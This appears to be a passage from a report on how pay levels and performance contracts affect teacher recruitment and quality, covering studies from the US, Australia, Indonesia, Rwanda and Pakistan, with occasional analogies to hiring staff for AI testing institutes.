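Many top-scoring women took up professions that had once been nearly closed to them. In 1992, 15 per cent of women scoring in the top tenth were managers, 6 per cent were accountants and 6 per cent were computer specialists. Almost as many were lawyers as teachers. But their most common occupation was clerical work, at 17 per cent, so better jobs don't account for everyone who chose not to teach.

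Men partly made up the loss. The average new male teacher rose from the 61st percentile of men to the 65th, though the samples of male teachers are small. The rise may have happened because men now had to compete with able women for other jobs. Among men and women together, the share of teachers from the top tenth fell from 18.9 per cent to 13.7 per cent.

The 1964 survey covered only white women in Wisconsin, but a national survey from the early 1970s gives an even higher starting point, with over a quarter of new female teachers in the top tenth. The scores also only rank teachers against their contemporaries. Teachers in 2000 had better-educated parents than teachers in 1964 and may have known more, even though they ranked lower.

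### Pulled away or pushed out

Better jobs may have pulled able women out of teaching. The share of working women graduates aged 25 to 34 who were teachers fell from more than half in 1964 to 15 per cent in 2000. Over roughly the same period, women went from being rare among young lawyers to being almost as common there as in the workforce.

Alternatively, flat pay may have pushed them out. Teachers' unions won the right to bargain collectively in some cities and states during the 1960s, and in many more over the next 20 years. Their contracts raised average pay modestly but rewarded seniority and qualifications rather than performance.

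An employer can act on only one of the two explanations. A school district can't reverse women's progress in law and medicine, and shouldn't want to, but it can change its own pay scale.

Hoxby and Leigh tried to measure the two causes separately in *Pulled Away or Pushed Out?* (2004), and described their method for general readers in *Why America's Top Female College Graduates Aren't Teaching* (2005). They used surveys of women who graduated between 1961 and 1997, which recorded each woman's college, first occupation and early earnings. The surveys didn't include aptitude tests, so Hoxby and Leigh sorted the women into six groups by their college's average score on the SAT, the main American college entrance test.

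For each group, they considered the average pay of teachers and the pay of men from similar colleges in other jobs. They measured pay compression by the difference between average teacher pay and what teachers from the group's colleges earned, and pay parity between the sexes by the ratio of women's pay to men's in those other jobs.

Teachers' pay became more compressed and women's relative pay outside teaching improved over the same 40 years, but at different times in different states. Michigan, Massachusetts and Rhode Island had heavily unionised teachers by the early 1960s, while collective bargaining spread slowly in the South. Hoxby and Leigh therefore counted only the compression that followed changes in six kinds of state law that helped or hindered unions, such as a right to bargain collectively or a ban on deducting union dues from pay. They then estimated how many teachers would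 have come from each type of college if pay hadn't become more compressed, and separately if women's relative pay outside teaching hadn't improved.

In some states, the pay gap between new teachers from the most and least selective colleges almost disappeared between 1963 and 2000. Pay for those from the most selective colleges fell from 157 per cent of the average new teacher's pay to 98 per cent, while pay for those from the least selective rose from 73 per cent to 100 per cent. In other occupations, the earnings of women from selective colleges rose from 77 per cent of comparable men's earnings to 84 per cent, a much smaller change.

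The share of new female teachers from the most selective colleges fell from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Hoxby and Leigh attributed about 80 per cent of this fall to pay compression and 9 per cent to pay parity. Compression had the larger effect because it changed more than parity did, though equal changes in the two had roughly the same effect on a woman's choice.

The share of teachers from the least selective colleges rose from 16 per cent to 36 per cent. Pay compression explains only about a quarter of that rise, and much of the rest came from more people graduating from such colleges. Flat pay therefore explains the loss of the strongest candidates far better than the arrival of weaker ones.

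### How far to trust the 80 per cent

The estimate assumes that union laws changed who taught only by changing pay. But unions also negotiated over working conditions and job security. If able women disliked workplaces that promoted by seniority, for example, the method would count their departure as an effect of pay compression.

Hoxby and Leigh also had to assume that teachers' position within each group of colleges stayed the same. A constant gap, such as teachers always scoring 50 points below the average student at their college, wouldn't distort the change over time. But if teachers came increasingly from the bottom of the class, the method would understate the decline.

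A third problem is how the surveys measured pay in other jobs. They recorded earnings one to three years after graduation, when a future doctor or lawyer may still be a student. They probably missed much of what these professions had come to offer women, and so understated the draw of jobs outside teaching.

Bacolod (2007), in *Do Alternative Opportunities Matter?*, gives more weight to the pull of other professions. She measured women's quality by their test scores, the selectivity of the colleges they attended and the characteristics of their spouses, since people tend to marry others like themselves. Between 1960 and 1990, the quality of young women entering teaching fell markedly, while the quality of those entering other professions rose. Her estimates suggest that women's growing professional opportunities were a significant cause of the decline in teaching.

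Her result conflicts less with Hoxby and Leigh's than it seems to. Their 9 per cent covers only the narrowing gap between women's and men's pay, not any rise in what other professions paid able people of both sexes. Hoxby and Leigh suspected that such a rise had made compression more damaging, and Hoxby called the two changes together "really a bad combination" in Harvard Magazine's *Blackboard Brain Drain*.

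When causes reinforce each other in this way, there may be no single correct way to divide the result between them. Suppose a woman would leave teaching only if its pay became flat and a law firm would also hire her. She would have stayed if either condition had been absent, so her whole departure can be attributed to either one. The evidence supports the Roy model's general prediction much better than it supports any exact split between the causes.

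### Does a teacher's test score matter?

All these studies measure academic aptitude, which isn't the same as skill in a classroom. Corcoran and colleagues defend the measure by citing earlier research. In Alabama, for example, a one-standard-deviation increase in teachers' scores on the ACT, another college entrance test, was associated with an increase of a tenth of a standard deviation in pupils' reading scores between third and fourth grades.

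Education Next's *Gains in Teacher Quality* also says the evidence generally links strong cognitive skills to success in raising pupils' scores. But Corcoran and colleagues themselves note that qualities researchers can't observe, such as patience or an ability to communicate, may matter more to pupils than experience, certification and degrees. More recent research has found that SAT scores and academic credentials predict a new teacher's effectiveness weakly at best.

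The average new female teacher's score fell by 0.14 standard deviations between 1964 and 2000. If pupils score a tenth of a standard deviation higher when their teacher scores a full standard deviation higher, as the Alabama figure suggests, that fall would have lowered pupils' scores by about 0.014 standard deviations, or less than one percentile point for a typical pupil in a year. This calculation is rough because the two studies compare teachers with different groups, but the decline in aptitude alone probably did little harm to the average pupil.

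Schools may still have lost many good teachers. Di Carlo, in *Has Teacher Quality Declined Over Time?*, asks how much other employers reward the skills that make a great teacher. If they reward them well, many good teachers could leave without much change in average test scores. Researchers need to measure teaching itself to find out whether that happened.

### Teachers who started in a recession

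Nagler, Piopiunik and West (2020), in *Weak Markets, Strong Teachers*, compared teachers in Florida's public schools who started during a recession with those who started in better times, using a sample of more than 30,000. Graduates have worse alternatives to teaching in a recession, while demand for teachers depends mainly on the number of pupils. Teaching therefore becomes relatively more attractive even if its pay and conditions stay the same. People's decisions to teach don't cause recessions, so the direction of cause and effect is clear.

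They measured each teacher's value added, meaning the teacher's estimated contribution to pupils' test scores. In simplified form, the equation for a pupil's score is

*A* = *αA*₋₁ + *βX* + *θ* + error

where *A*₋₁ is the pupil's score a year earlier, *X* stands for characteristics of the pupil, class and school, and *θ* is the teacher's value added. If a teacher's pupils regularly do better than their earlier scores and circumstances predict, *θ* is high. Nagler and colleagues used fourth- and fifth-grade teachers, who usually teach every subject to one class. They then compared *θ* between recession and other entrants with the same number of years in the job, since teachers improve with experience.

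In Nagler and colleagues' 2019 working paper, teachers who entered the profession during recessions had value added in mathematics 0.11 standard deviations higher than other teachers. Their advantage in reading was about half that. American employers reward skill with numbers about twice as much as skill with words, so a fall in pay outside teaching should affect people with mathematical talent more.

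Teachers who are 0.11 standard deviations better raise pupils' scores by only about 0.02 standard deviations a year. But most recession entrants would have become teachers anyway. If one in ten chose teaching because of the recession, those recruits must be about one standard deviation better than the people they displaced, and their pupils would gain about 0.2 standard deviations. If three in ten did, they would be about 0.37 standard deviations better than the people they displaced. The study can't show the true proportion.

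The timing supports the explanation. Recessions one to three years before or after a teacher started had no effect, and recessions at the ages when most people enter or finish college had almost none. Unemployment outside agriculture when a teacher started predicted value added, but unemployment in agriculture, where few potential teachers would work, did not. The effect varied between downturns, and people who started in 1980 to 1982 were no better than average. It was stronger among those who became teachers later than usual, which may matter for AI oversight, where employers often recruit people who already have other careers.

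Teachers who started during recessions might instead look better because schools hire fewer people in a downturn and choose them more carefully. The researchers couldn't rule this out, but the number of new teachers wasn't significantly related to the business cycle. Careful hiring should also mainly keep out bad teachers, but the recession starters' advantage was, if anything, largest among the best teachers.

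Weak teachers who started in recessions didn't seem more likely to quit, either. Among people who began teaching during the study and later left, those who had started in recessions were better teachers than those who had started in other years, so the recession group's advantage shrank over time. But the data don't show who had left before 2001, and many of the teachers had started decades earlier.

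The Florida study also partly answers Di Carlo's question. Nagler and colleagues cite research on about 35,000 teachers who left the state's public schools for other industries. Those whose value added was one standard deviation higher earned 6 to 8 per cent more in their new jobs. Other employers therefore pay more for good teachers, or people like them, even though college entrance scores are a poor way to identify them.

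But a recession also makes secure jobs more attractive, and Nagler and colleagues can't separate the effect of lower outside earnings from the effect of a lower chance of finding other work. In a 2025 working paper, Deneault, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, points out that business cycles make some features of an occupation more noticeable, and that people often choose an occupation well in advance. Some of Florida's recruits may have wanted security more than money. If so, an employer that raised salaries but could easily dismiss new staff might not attract the same people.

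The academic ability of new American teachers rose after the studies of long-term decline ended. Nagler and colleagues suggest that the financial crisis of 2008–09 may explain this rise. If so, the improvement could fade when other employers start hiring again.

### Starting pay in Australia

Teachers' own pay can have a similar effect. *Teacher pay and teacher aptitude* (Leigh, 2012) used the test scores of everyone admitted to an Australian university between 1989 and 2003, and compared states whose teacher pay had changed by different amounts. A 1 per cent rise in the starting salary raised the average aptitude of students entering teacher training by 0.6 percentile ranks. If larger rises had a proportional effect, a 10 per cent rise would raise the average by six percentile ranks.

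Better recruits might also cause higher pay, if schools paid able teachers more. Leigh therefore repeated the analysis using only pay differences that came from the public schools' uniform salary schedules, which don't depend on a teacher's ability, and the result held.

The effect was strongest for students in the middle of the aptitude range. A general pay rise may therefore do more to raise the aptitude of the typical recruit than to attract the exceptional people American schools lost. Leigh also found some evidence that wider pay differences in other occupations lowered the aptitude of future teachers, as the Roy model predicts.

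*How and why has teacher quality changed in Australia?* reports that the average percentile rank of people entering teacher training fell from 74 to 61 between 1983 and 2003, while teachers' pay fell substantially relative to that of other graduates. These trends alone prove little, because much else changed over those 20 years. Leigh's comparison between states is better evidence that pay was part of the cause, though he measured only the aptitude of students entering the courses, not how well they later taught.

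### What happened when Indonesia doubled teachers' pay

The best-known evidence against raising teachers' pay comes from Indonesia, where the government permanently doubled teachers' base salaries. In *Double for nothing?*, De Ree, Muralidharan and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment in which teachers at randomly chosen schools received the increase early, and compared them with similar teachers who were still waiting for it.

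De Ree and colleagues found that after two and three years, the extra money had not improved measures of teachers' effort and had no effect on what pupils learned. This is strong evidence against the idea that staff who feel better paid will work harder in return.

The experiment by de Ree and colleagues changed when existing teachers received the money rather than who became a teacher, so it isn't evidence about recruitment. Anyone considering the profession could expect the higher salary eventually, whichever school they joined. De Ree and colleagues limit their conclusion to the effort and productivity of existing public employees, and in a 2017 presentation they treated attracting better applicants as a separate argument for higher pay. They measured an effect on effort, while the Florida and Australian studies concern selection into teaching.

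Even when higher pay attracts better recruits, it can take years to improve a workforce. Suppose a school system replaces 5 per cent of its teachers each year, and a pay rise makes every new recruit half a standard deviation better than before. After three years of paying every teacher the higher salary, only about 14 per cent of the teachers are new, and average quality has risen by just 0.07 standard deviations.

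Raising pay only for new teachers would save money compared with raising it for everyone, and Nagler and colleagues calculate that it might be worthwhile. A class taught for a year by someone who entered teaching during a recession gains about $13,000 in lifetime earnings, in present value, compared with the roughly $2,400 to $7,100 a year that they estimate a recession cuts from a graduate's pay outside teaching. But they warn that it may be hard to raise pay for new teachers alone, and experienced staff would have good reason to object.

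A government AI institute whose testers served two-year terms would see results much sooner. It would also have to keep offering attractive terms, because one bad hiring round would affect half its staff.

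## Hiring teachers on performance contracts: experiments in Rwanda and Pakistan

In Florida and Australia, teaching attracted stronger people when it paid better relative to other jobs. An employer with a fixed budget can instead spend the same money on rewards for results. Researchers in Rwanda and Pakistan have tested whether this attracts better teachers. They used performance contracts, a form of accountability-linked pay in which a bonus or raise depends on how well the teacher does.

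### Safelite as a benchmark

The windscreen company Safelite shows what performance pay can do when output is easy to count. Under its piece-rate plan, installers earned about $20 for each piece of glass they fitted and were guaranteed about $11 an hour. Lazear had monthly records of 3,707 installers over 19 months. Because the company phased the plan in, he could observe many of them before and after they moved to piece rates.

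The average installer fitted 2.69 pieces a day under hourly wages and 3.23 under piece rates. Lazear first estimated the gain at 36 per cent in logarithms, which is a rise of 43 per cent, close to the 44 per cent he gave in the journal version. His lower figure of 20 per cent compares each installer only with himself, so it measures effort alone. The rest of the gain probably came mostly from selection, although the order in which Safelite moved its workers to the new plan could also have contributed.

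Sick leave gives clearer evidence of selection. Paid sick hours fell by almost 60 per cent, although individual installers took about as much sick leave as before. Those who took the most tended to leave the company, and Safelite's new hires took less.

The evidence that piece rates attracted better recruits is weaker. Installers who joined under piece rates fitted 3.00 pieces a day, while those who had joined earlier fitted 3.17 once they were on piece rates too. Lazear argues that the newcomers were still the better group, because they had less experience and output rises steeply with experience. But Shaw and Lazear, who also studied installers at a car-glass company, found that people who stay longer produce more and learn faster from the start. So experienced installers may do well partly because the weaker ones have left, in which case Lazear's argument overstates how good the newcomers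 were.

Safelite's managers didn't randomize which terms people saw before applying, which is necessary to measure how the terms affect who is recruited.

### How the Rwandan experiment worked

Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment reported in *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants* while the Rwandan government was hiring primary school teachers for the 2016 school year. The jobs were in grades 4 to 6, and the six districts involved accounted for over 60 per cent of the country's planned recruitment.

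Leaver and colleagues designed the performance contract with the education ministry and the national education board. It ranked the teachers in each district by a score:

score = ½*L* + ½*I*

Here *L* is how much the teacher's pupils learned, and *I* combines the teacher's attendance, lesson preparation and classroom practice, which observers checked on unannounced visits. The top fifth of teachers on the performance contract received a bonus of 100,000 Rwandan francs (about $136, or 15 per cent of a year's salary), and the rest received none. Every teacher on the fixed-wage contract received 20,000 francs. A teacher with an average chance of reaching the top fifth could expect 20,000 francs from either contract, so the two cost the government the same.

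Under the learning measure, each teacher effectively competed with others who taught a similar mix of strong and weak pupils, so a capable candidate had no reason to fear that a difficult class would cost her the bonus.

Rwandan districts recruit teachers separately for mathematics and science, modern languages, and social studies, and applicants need a teacher-training qualification in the right group of subjects. The six districts in the experiment therefore had 18 labour markets. Leaver and colleagues randomly chose seven for advertising performance contracts and seven for advertising fixed wages. Logistical problems left the other four with a mixture. The researchers publicised the terms on the radio, on posters and at job fairs in the training colleges before people decided whether to apply.

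After the districts had placed the new teachers, the researchers randomly assigned the 164 schools that received them to one of the two contracts, regardless of which one the teachers had applied for. All teachers of grades 4 to 6 got the performance contract in 85 schools and the fixed wage in the other 79.

This second draw separates a contract's effect on who applies from its effect on effort. Recruits who answered different advertisements but work under the same contract have the same incentives, so a difference in their average results reflects who applied. Comparing recruits who answered the same advertisement but work under different contracts shows the effect on effort.

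A surprise change of contract could have made some recruits resentful, which might have affected their teaching, so the researchers promised each recruit an extra 80,000 francs for staying until the end of the year. Someone who had hoped to win 100,000 francs but ended up on the fixed wage would now get that amount for certain. Nobody refused the new contract, and the researchers found no sign that the surprise affected pupils' learning.

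### Who applied, and how well they taught

The performance contract didn't change the academic quality of the applicants. Their final exam scores from teacher training had almost identical distributions under the two advertisements. Any difference in the average score was probably smaller than 0.02, or about 0.13 standard deviations.

Soon after the new teachers started work, Leaver and colleagues tested how well they knew their subject by timing them as they marked a pupil's exam script. Those who had applied for the performance contract scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than the other recruits, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the contract didn't change recruits' measured skill. That is convincing for applicants' exam scores but less so for the marking task, where the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall.

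The performance contract attracted people who were less generous in an experiment. Each teacher received 2,000 francs and could keep the money or spend any part of it on notebooks and pens for pupils at the school. Recruits who had applied for the performance contract gave away a share about 10 percentage points smaller. Critics of performance pay often predict this, but a recruit's generosity in the experiment was barely related to her value added as a teacher.

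The table gives the performance contract's effects on pupils' learning, in standard deviations. The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals, the ranges of effects compatible with the data.

| | First year | Second year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection: the teacher applied for the performance contract | −0.03 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.16) | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.08) |
| Effort: the teacher worked under it | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.15) | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.28) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.21) |

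In the second year, the two effects add up to 0.20 standard deviations, of which effort accounts for four-fifths. Only the effort effect is clearly different from zero. The estimated selection effect of 0.04 would be enough to raise a teacher's value added from the middle of the fixed-wage recruits to above the 73rd percentile. If that estimate is right, the advertisement meaningfully improved the quality of recruits, but the data are also compatible with no difference or a small loss.

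The effort effect may have grown in the second year because new teachers needed time to settle in, or because the tests measured their work less precisely in the first year. The effect didn't grow among teachers who had been at the schools before the experiment, which supports the settling-in explanation.

In spot checks, attendance was also 8 percentage points higher among recruits on the performance contract than among those on the fixed wage, who were already present nearly 90 per cent of the time. Observers rated the classroom practice of recruits on the performance contract 0.10 points higher on a scale from 0 to 3. These recruits were no more likely to have a lesson plan, even though planning counted towards the bonus.

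About 80 per cent of recruits on each contract were still at their schools at the start of the second year, and the performance contract didn't noticeably change how skilled or generous the leavers were. But the researchers counted them before anyone knew who had won the first year's bonus. Four-fifths of teachers were about to get nothing, and some might have looked for other work when they found out. At the end of the second year, recruits on the performance contract were no more likely than the others to say they expected to leave, which suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale.

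### Letting teachers in Pakistan choose

In *Inducing Positive Sorting through Performance Pay*, Brown and Andrabi (2023) studied selection among about 7,000 people already teaching in 243 private schools in Pakistan. They first had teachers choose between a flat raise and one that depended on performance. They then randomly assigned schools to flat or performance-based raises, so some teachers worked under the terms they had chosen and others didn't.

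Performance pay attracted teachers with higher underlying ability and those who improved more when their pay depended on results. A teacher might be unremarkable on a flat salary but still be a good hire for a school with performance pay, because she would work much harder there.

Taking both kinds of selection into account, Brown and Andrabi estimate that the total effect of performance pay on test scores is twice its effect on existing staff. Half of the total therefore comes from teachers sorting themselves between schools, and an evaluation that followed only the original teachers would miss it.

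That benefit goes to the individual school, and a whole country might gain less. If good teachers move from schools without performance pay to schools with it, the schools they leave lose what the others gain. Performance pay increases the total supply of good teachers only if it brings in people who would otherwise have done other work, or keeps good teachers from leaving the profession.

### What candidates know about themselves

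Pay for results can attract stronger candidates only if they know they are stronger. In Pakistan, teachers knew more than their principals did about their own ability and their likely response to incentives. Better teachers were also more likely to choose performance pay when they had better information about their own quality.

The Rwandan applicants were probably less sure of their chances of earning the bonus. Their average age was 27, and many would have had little teaching experience to judge by. They knew their exam results, but the bonus depended on what they and their pupils did in the classroom.

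The Rwandan bonus is worth more to a good candidate if she can judge her own ability accurately. Suppose she believes she is one standard deviation better than the average teacher. If such beliefs correlate at only 0.2 with teachers' eventual scores, she has about a 26 per cent chance of reaching the top fifth and can expect about 26,000 francs. With a correlation of 0.5, these figures rise to about 35 per cent and 35,000 francs. With perfect self-knowledge and perfect measurement, she would be certain of the full 100,000. A candidate with no idea of her ability would expect 20,000 francs, the same as under the fixed wage, so the performance contract would attract her only if she liked taking risks.

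An AI testing institute might therefore see little selection if it offered performance contracts to new graduates, and more if it offered them to people who had tested several models and later learned what they had missed. Testers who never learn what they missed may remain as uncertain as the graduates.

Employers may also learn about candidates from the choices they make. Rwandan districts hired without interviews, and neither exam scores nor the marking task revealed the quality that seemed to make the performance-contract recruits better teachers in their second year. Leaver and colleagues infer that districts would struggle to find these teachers by screening applicants more carefully. That inference depends on a selection effect that may be zero, but Brown and Andrabi's results are consistent with it, because their teachers had information that principals lacked.

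### The bonus and the alternatives

The Rwandan bonus was also small compared with the gap between teaching and other salaries. In a 2017 labour survey, recent graduates of the training colleges earned an average of 43,431 francs a month in teaching and 56,347 in other salaried jobs, a difference of about 155,000 francs a year. Even a candidate who was certain to win the bonus would gain only 80,000 francs over the fixed-wage contract, about half of that difference. The survey sample was small, but the comparison suggests that the contract was unlikely to attract many good people who already had better-paid work.

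The bonus was uncertain as well as small. A teacher just below the top fifth got nothing, the scheme was due to last only two years, and a recruit couldn't know how strong the other teachers in her district would be. A candidate who disliked risk might have preferred the fixed wage even if she expected to do well.

In terms of the Roy model, the contract made teaching pay rise only slightly faster with ability, and many capable graduates could still earn more elsewhere. Only 37 per cent of recent graduates in the survey were teaching, and nearly a quarter of the posts of teachers who left their schools were still vacant the following year.

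The Pakistani teachers had an easier decision because they were already in the profession and had to choose only which kind of raise they wanted. They could pick performance pay without giving up a better job. More people would change their choice of raise than would change career for the same money. Brown and Andrabi also found stronger selection among teachers for whom switching was easier.

The two experiments may disagree less than their headline results suggest. The Rwandan experiment randomised only 18 labour markets, so its estimate of selection is much less precise than its estimate of effort. The second-year confidence interval for selection reaches 0.16 standard deviations, as large as the estimated effort effect. The Rwandan results therefore can't exclude the Pakistani finding that selection contributes half of the total effect.

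On one point, the Rwandan evidence weakly contradicts the evidence from Pakistan, where performance contracts attracted teachers who respond strongly to incentives. If the same had happened in Rwanda, recruits who applied for a performance contract should have improved more than the others when they worked under one. They improved slightly less, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Newly qualified teachers may not know how they will respond to a bonus until they have worked for one.

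Neither experiment shows who would train as a teacher if performance contracts were permanent, because the Rwandan applicants had already qualified and the Pakistani teachers already had jobs. A student choosing a course might respond more to a lasting change in pay than a graduate does to a two-year scheme, or might ignore a bonus that is several years away.

### Teaching to the test

Safelite could prevent careless work because a badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon, and the company knew who had fitted it. The installer had to replace it in his own time and pay for the glass before he could take on any more paid work. Under a second system, Safelite gave the unpaid repair to a randomly chosen colleague at the same shop. The other installers then pressed anyone whose work kept coming back to improve or resign.

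The Rwandan contract tried to limit distortion by rewarding several things at once. The researchers also made the tests hard to manipulate. Outsiders gave them and read the questions aloud. At the end of the first year, half the pupils in most of the classes tested were new to the sample, so teachers couldn't concentrate on the children who had taken the earlier test. The researchers drew pupils' names from a register compiled at the start of the year, so a school gained nothing by removing weak pupils before the exam.

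These precautions protect the test scores, but Leaver and colleagues measured nothing about the pupils beyond their results in five core subjects. The researchers raise the possibilities that teachers neglected curiosity or behaviour and that less generous recruits influenced their pupils. The higher classroom ratings may also be misleading, because teachers could have made a special effort while being observed.

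In Pakistan, *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) compared three arrangements in 230 schools. Some teachers' pay depended on their pupils' test scores, some teachers' pay depended on their manager's evaluation, and others had no incentive. Both kinds of incentive raised test scores by similar amounts, but pupils did worse on other outcomes only when pay depended on test scores.

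This fits with the finding that principals know less than teachers about teachers' ability, because a principal who cannot predict who will do well under an incentive may still recognise good work after watching it for a year. The head of an AI testing team could notice that someone pursued an important but fruitless line of investigation, which a count of flaws found would not show. But the method depends on the manager wanting the work done well. A manager who is also responsible for launching the model may give a lower rating to a tester who delays it.

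The results of pay for performance also depend on which measures are easiest to improve. *Teacher performance pay* reports on a separate trial in Pakistani public schools, which linked bonuses to schoolwide gains in exam scores and enrolment and to the share of pupils who sat the exam. By the third year, enrolment had risen by 4.1 per cent and exam participation by 3.4 percentage points, but scores hadn't improved in any year. Teachers may have focused on getting more pupils to enrol and sit the exam because that was easier than improving lessons. The extra pupils may also have been weaker and lowered the average score, which would hide some improvement in teaching.

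Distortion can affect selection too. A contract that pays for test scores attracts people who expect to raise them, and Brown and Andrabi's results suggest that these people are often right about their ability. They may not be the best at teaching patience or independent thought. If the two talents rarely go together, a more accurate test would make the problem worse by more reliably attracting specialists in the part of the job it measures.

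## School reforms that tied pay and dismissal to evaluation: Wisconsin, Washington and Dallas

The experiments in Rwanda and Pakistan did not settle how performance contracts would affect the supply of teachers if they stayed in place. Some American states and cities have changed the terms for every teacher in the system, with no planned end date. Researchers could then see who moved, who left and, to some extent, who still wanted to become a teacher.

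### Wisconsin: two kinds of pay under one law

Until 2011, Wisconsin school districts negotiated salary schedules with teachers' unions, and these based a teacher's pay only on seniority and academic qualifications. That year the state passed Act 10, intended to help close a projected $3.6 billion budget deficit. Unions could now negotiate only over base pay, which could rise no faster than inflation, and districts could set individual salaries without union consent. Teachers also had to pay more towards their pensions and health insurance.

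Biasi (2021), in *The Labor Market for Teachers under Different Pay Schemes*, compared districts that used this freedom with districts that kept seniority pay. Existing union agreements expired at different times in different districts, for reasons that were effectively random, so she could look for changes after each expiry. She classified the districts using their 2015 employee handbooks. The working paper, Biasi (2018), had handbooks from 224 districts, of which 122 still set pay by seniority and 102 set it flexibly.

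Appleton and Oshkosh, for example, are districts in the same commuting area, but only Appleton adopted flexible pay after Act 10. Before the act, a teacher with a master's degree and four years' experience earned about $47,000 in Appleton and $45,800 in Oshkosh. Afterwards, such a teacher could earn up to $68,000 in Appleton but no more than $43,000 in Oshkosh. Ten teachers moved from Oshkosh to Appleton in the next four years, compared with four in the previous four. All ten had above-median value added, and their pay rose by an average of $6,500 a year. The five who moved the other way all had below-median value added. These numbers are tiny, but the pattern is what the Roy model predicts.

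The pattern also held across the state. Biasi reports in Education Next's *Wisconsin's Act 10, Flexible Pay, and the Impact on Teacher Labor Markets* that moves between districts more than doubled. Teachers who moved to flexible-pay districts after the old agreements expired were more effective, by over one standard deviation, than those who had moved there before. The quality of teachers moving to seniority-pay districts didn't change. The share of teachers leaving the state's public schools rose from 5 to 9 per cent, and the leavers were much weaker teachers where pay was flexible than where it still followed seniority.

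The districts had no formal measure of teachers' effectiveness and did not calculate value added, yet those with flexible pay gave larger raises to teachers with higher value added. Biasi told the American Economic Association's *Performance pay* (2021) that administrators look for teachers with certain characteristics or qualities. In Pakistan, principals knew less about teachers' ability than the teachers did, but Wisconsin's administrators evidently knew enough to reward more effective teachers on average.

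Flexible pay raised pupils' test scores slightly. Over five years, scores in flexible-pay districts rose 0.05 standard deviations relative to those in seniority-pay districts, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. Some of this gain came from effort, because teachers who stayed in flexible-pay districts also became more effective. Changes in who worked there raised average teacher effectiveness by 0.04 standard deviations relative to the other districts.

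Even this overstates the benefit to the state as a whole. When a good teacher moves from Oshkosh to Appleton, the gap between the districts widens both because Appleton gains her and because Oshkosh loses her. If the whole 0.04 had come from moves between two equal groups of districts, one group would have gained 0.02 and the other lost 0.02. When Biasi simulated every district rewarding quality, the workforce improved much less, because good teachers had less reason to move and the only gain came from weak teachers leaving. Her model assumed that the quality of new teachers would stay the same, so it leaves out any effect on who enters the profession.

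Districts also chose their own pay systems, and those that chose flexible pay already had higher salaries and fewer poor pupils. Biasi found that the two groups of districts had followed similar trends before Act 10, which makes it less likely that these differences explain the results.

Individual pay-setting can open a pay gap between men and women that a fixed schedule avoids. Wisconsin had no such gap in comparable teaching jobs before Act 10, but one emerged afterward. If it persisted, women would lose a full year's pay over a 35-year career. Women's value added was slightly higher than men's, but high value added brought raises only for men. The gap was almost zero in schools with a female principal and substantial in those run by men. In a survey, women were less likely than men to have negotiated their pay, mainly when they worked under a male superintendent. An employer that negotiates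 each AI overseer's salary could end up paying for willingness to bargain as well as for skill.

After Act 10, the share of retirement-eligible teachers leaving each year rose from 15 to 34 per cent. These teachers responded more strongly to a cut in current salary than to an equal cut in the value of their pension. Britain's AI Security Institute pays no pension contributions on its technical allowance. Judging by these teachers, it probably loses fewer people this way than it would by cutting the allowance itself.

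### Washington: one score for bonuses and dismissals

The public schools of Washington, D.C., wrote detailed rules for whom to reward, whereas Wisconsin left that decision to each district. In 2009 the schools' chancellor, Michelle Rhee, introduced IMPACT, which gives each teacher a yearly score from 100 to 400. For most teachers, classroom observations made up 75 per cent of the score. A school administrator normally carried out three of the five observations, and an expert from outside the school did the other two. Teachers got advance notice of only the first. For the minority who taught reading or mathematics in grades 4 to 8, value added counted for 50 per cent and observations for 25. The rest came mainly from contributions to the school and other measures of what pupils had learned, and principals could deduct points for lateness or absence.

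The score placed teachers in one of four categories, with these consequences in the first three years:

| Rating | Score | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Highly Effective | 350–400 | Bonus of up to $25,000; after two years in a row, a permanent raise of up to $27,000 a year |
| Effective | 250–349 | None |
| Minimally Effective | 175–249 | No normal annual raise; dismissal unless the next rating is higher |
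| Ineffective | Below 175 | Immediate dismissal |

The permanent raise was far larger than the Rwandan bonus. A new teacher in a high-poverty school who earned two top ratings in a row would gain about $185,000 in present value over 15 years, a 29 per cent increase in her earnings.

Dee and Wyckoff (2013), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, used the thresholds to measure the effects. Someone who scores 249 is almost the same teacher as someone who scores 250, but only the one with 249 faces dismissal. They estimated

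*Y* = *αD* + *f*(*S*) + *θX* + error

where *Y* is what happened the next year, such as whether the teacher stayed, and *D* is 1 for a score below the threshold and 0 otherwise. *S* is the score, *f*(*S*) is a line fitted on each side of the threshold, and *X* stands for the characteristics of the teacher and school. Better teachers may stay longer anyway, and the line allows for that. The remaining jump at the threshold, *α*, is the effect of the threat. They found no sign that anyone had adjusted scores to push teachers over the line.

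The threat of dismissal had no clear effect in the first year. In the second, about 20 per cent of teachers just above the threshold left, and a Minimally Effective rating made teachers 11 percentage points more likely to leave voluntarily. Teachers with that rating who stayed scored 12.6 points higher the next year than they otherwise would have. This gain was 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a teacher from the 10th percentile to the 15th.

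The two years probably differed because the threat of dismissal became more credible. In the first year, 85 of the 436 teachers in the sample with an initial Minimally Effective rating got it changed on appeal, compared with only three of 303 in the second. Teachers learned their second-year scores in the summer of 2011, when the district first dismissed people for two Minimally Effective ratings in a row.

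The improvement among teachers who stayed could come from effort or from selection, since those who knew they were about to improve may have been more willing to stay and face the next evaluation. Dee and Wyckoff doubt that teachers have such information, although the teachers in Brown and Andrabi's study had some.

At the upper threshold, teachers who had just qualified for a bonus, and would get the permanent raise if they repeated their rating, scored about 11 points higher the next year. This result is less certain because it shrank when Dee and Wyckoff looked only at teachers close to the threshold. Retention rose by about 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. About 90 per cent of teachers near the threshold were staying anyway, so a bonus could not have raised retention much. The comparison also can't show whether the bonuses attracted people to Washington, since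 it included only teachers who already worked there.

The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), an official American reviewer of education research, decided that the working paper didn't meet its standards. The paper lacked information the reviewers needed about who had dropped out of the sample and whether the groups had been similar at the start. The review came before the journal version, Dee and Wyckoff (2015).

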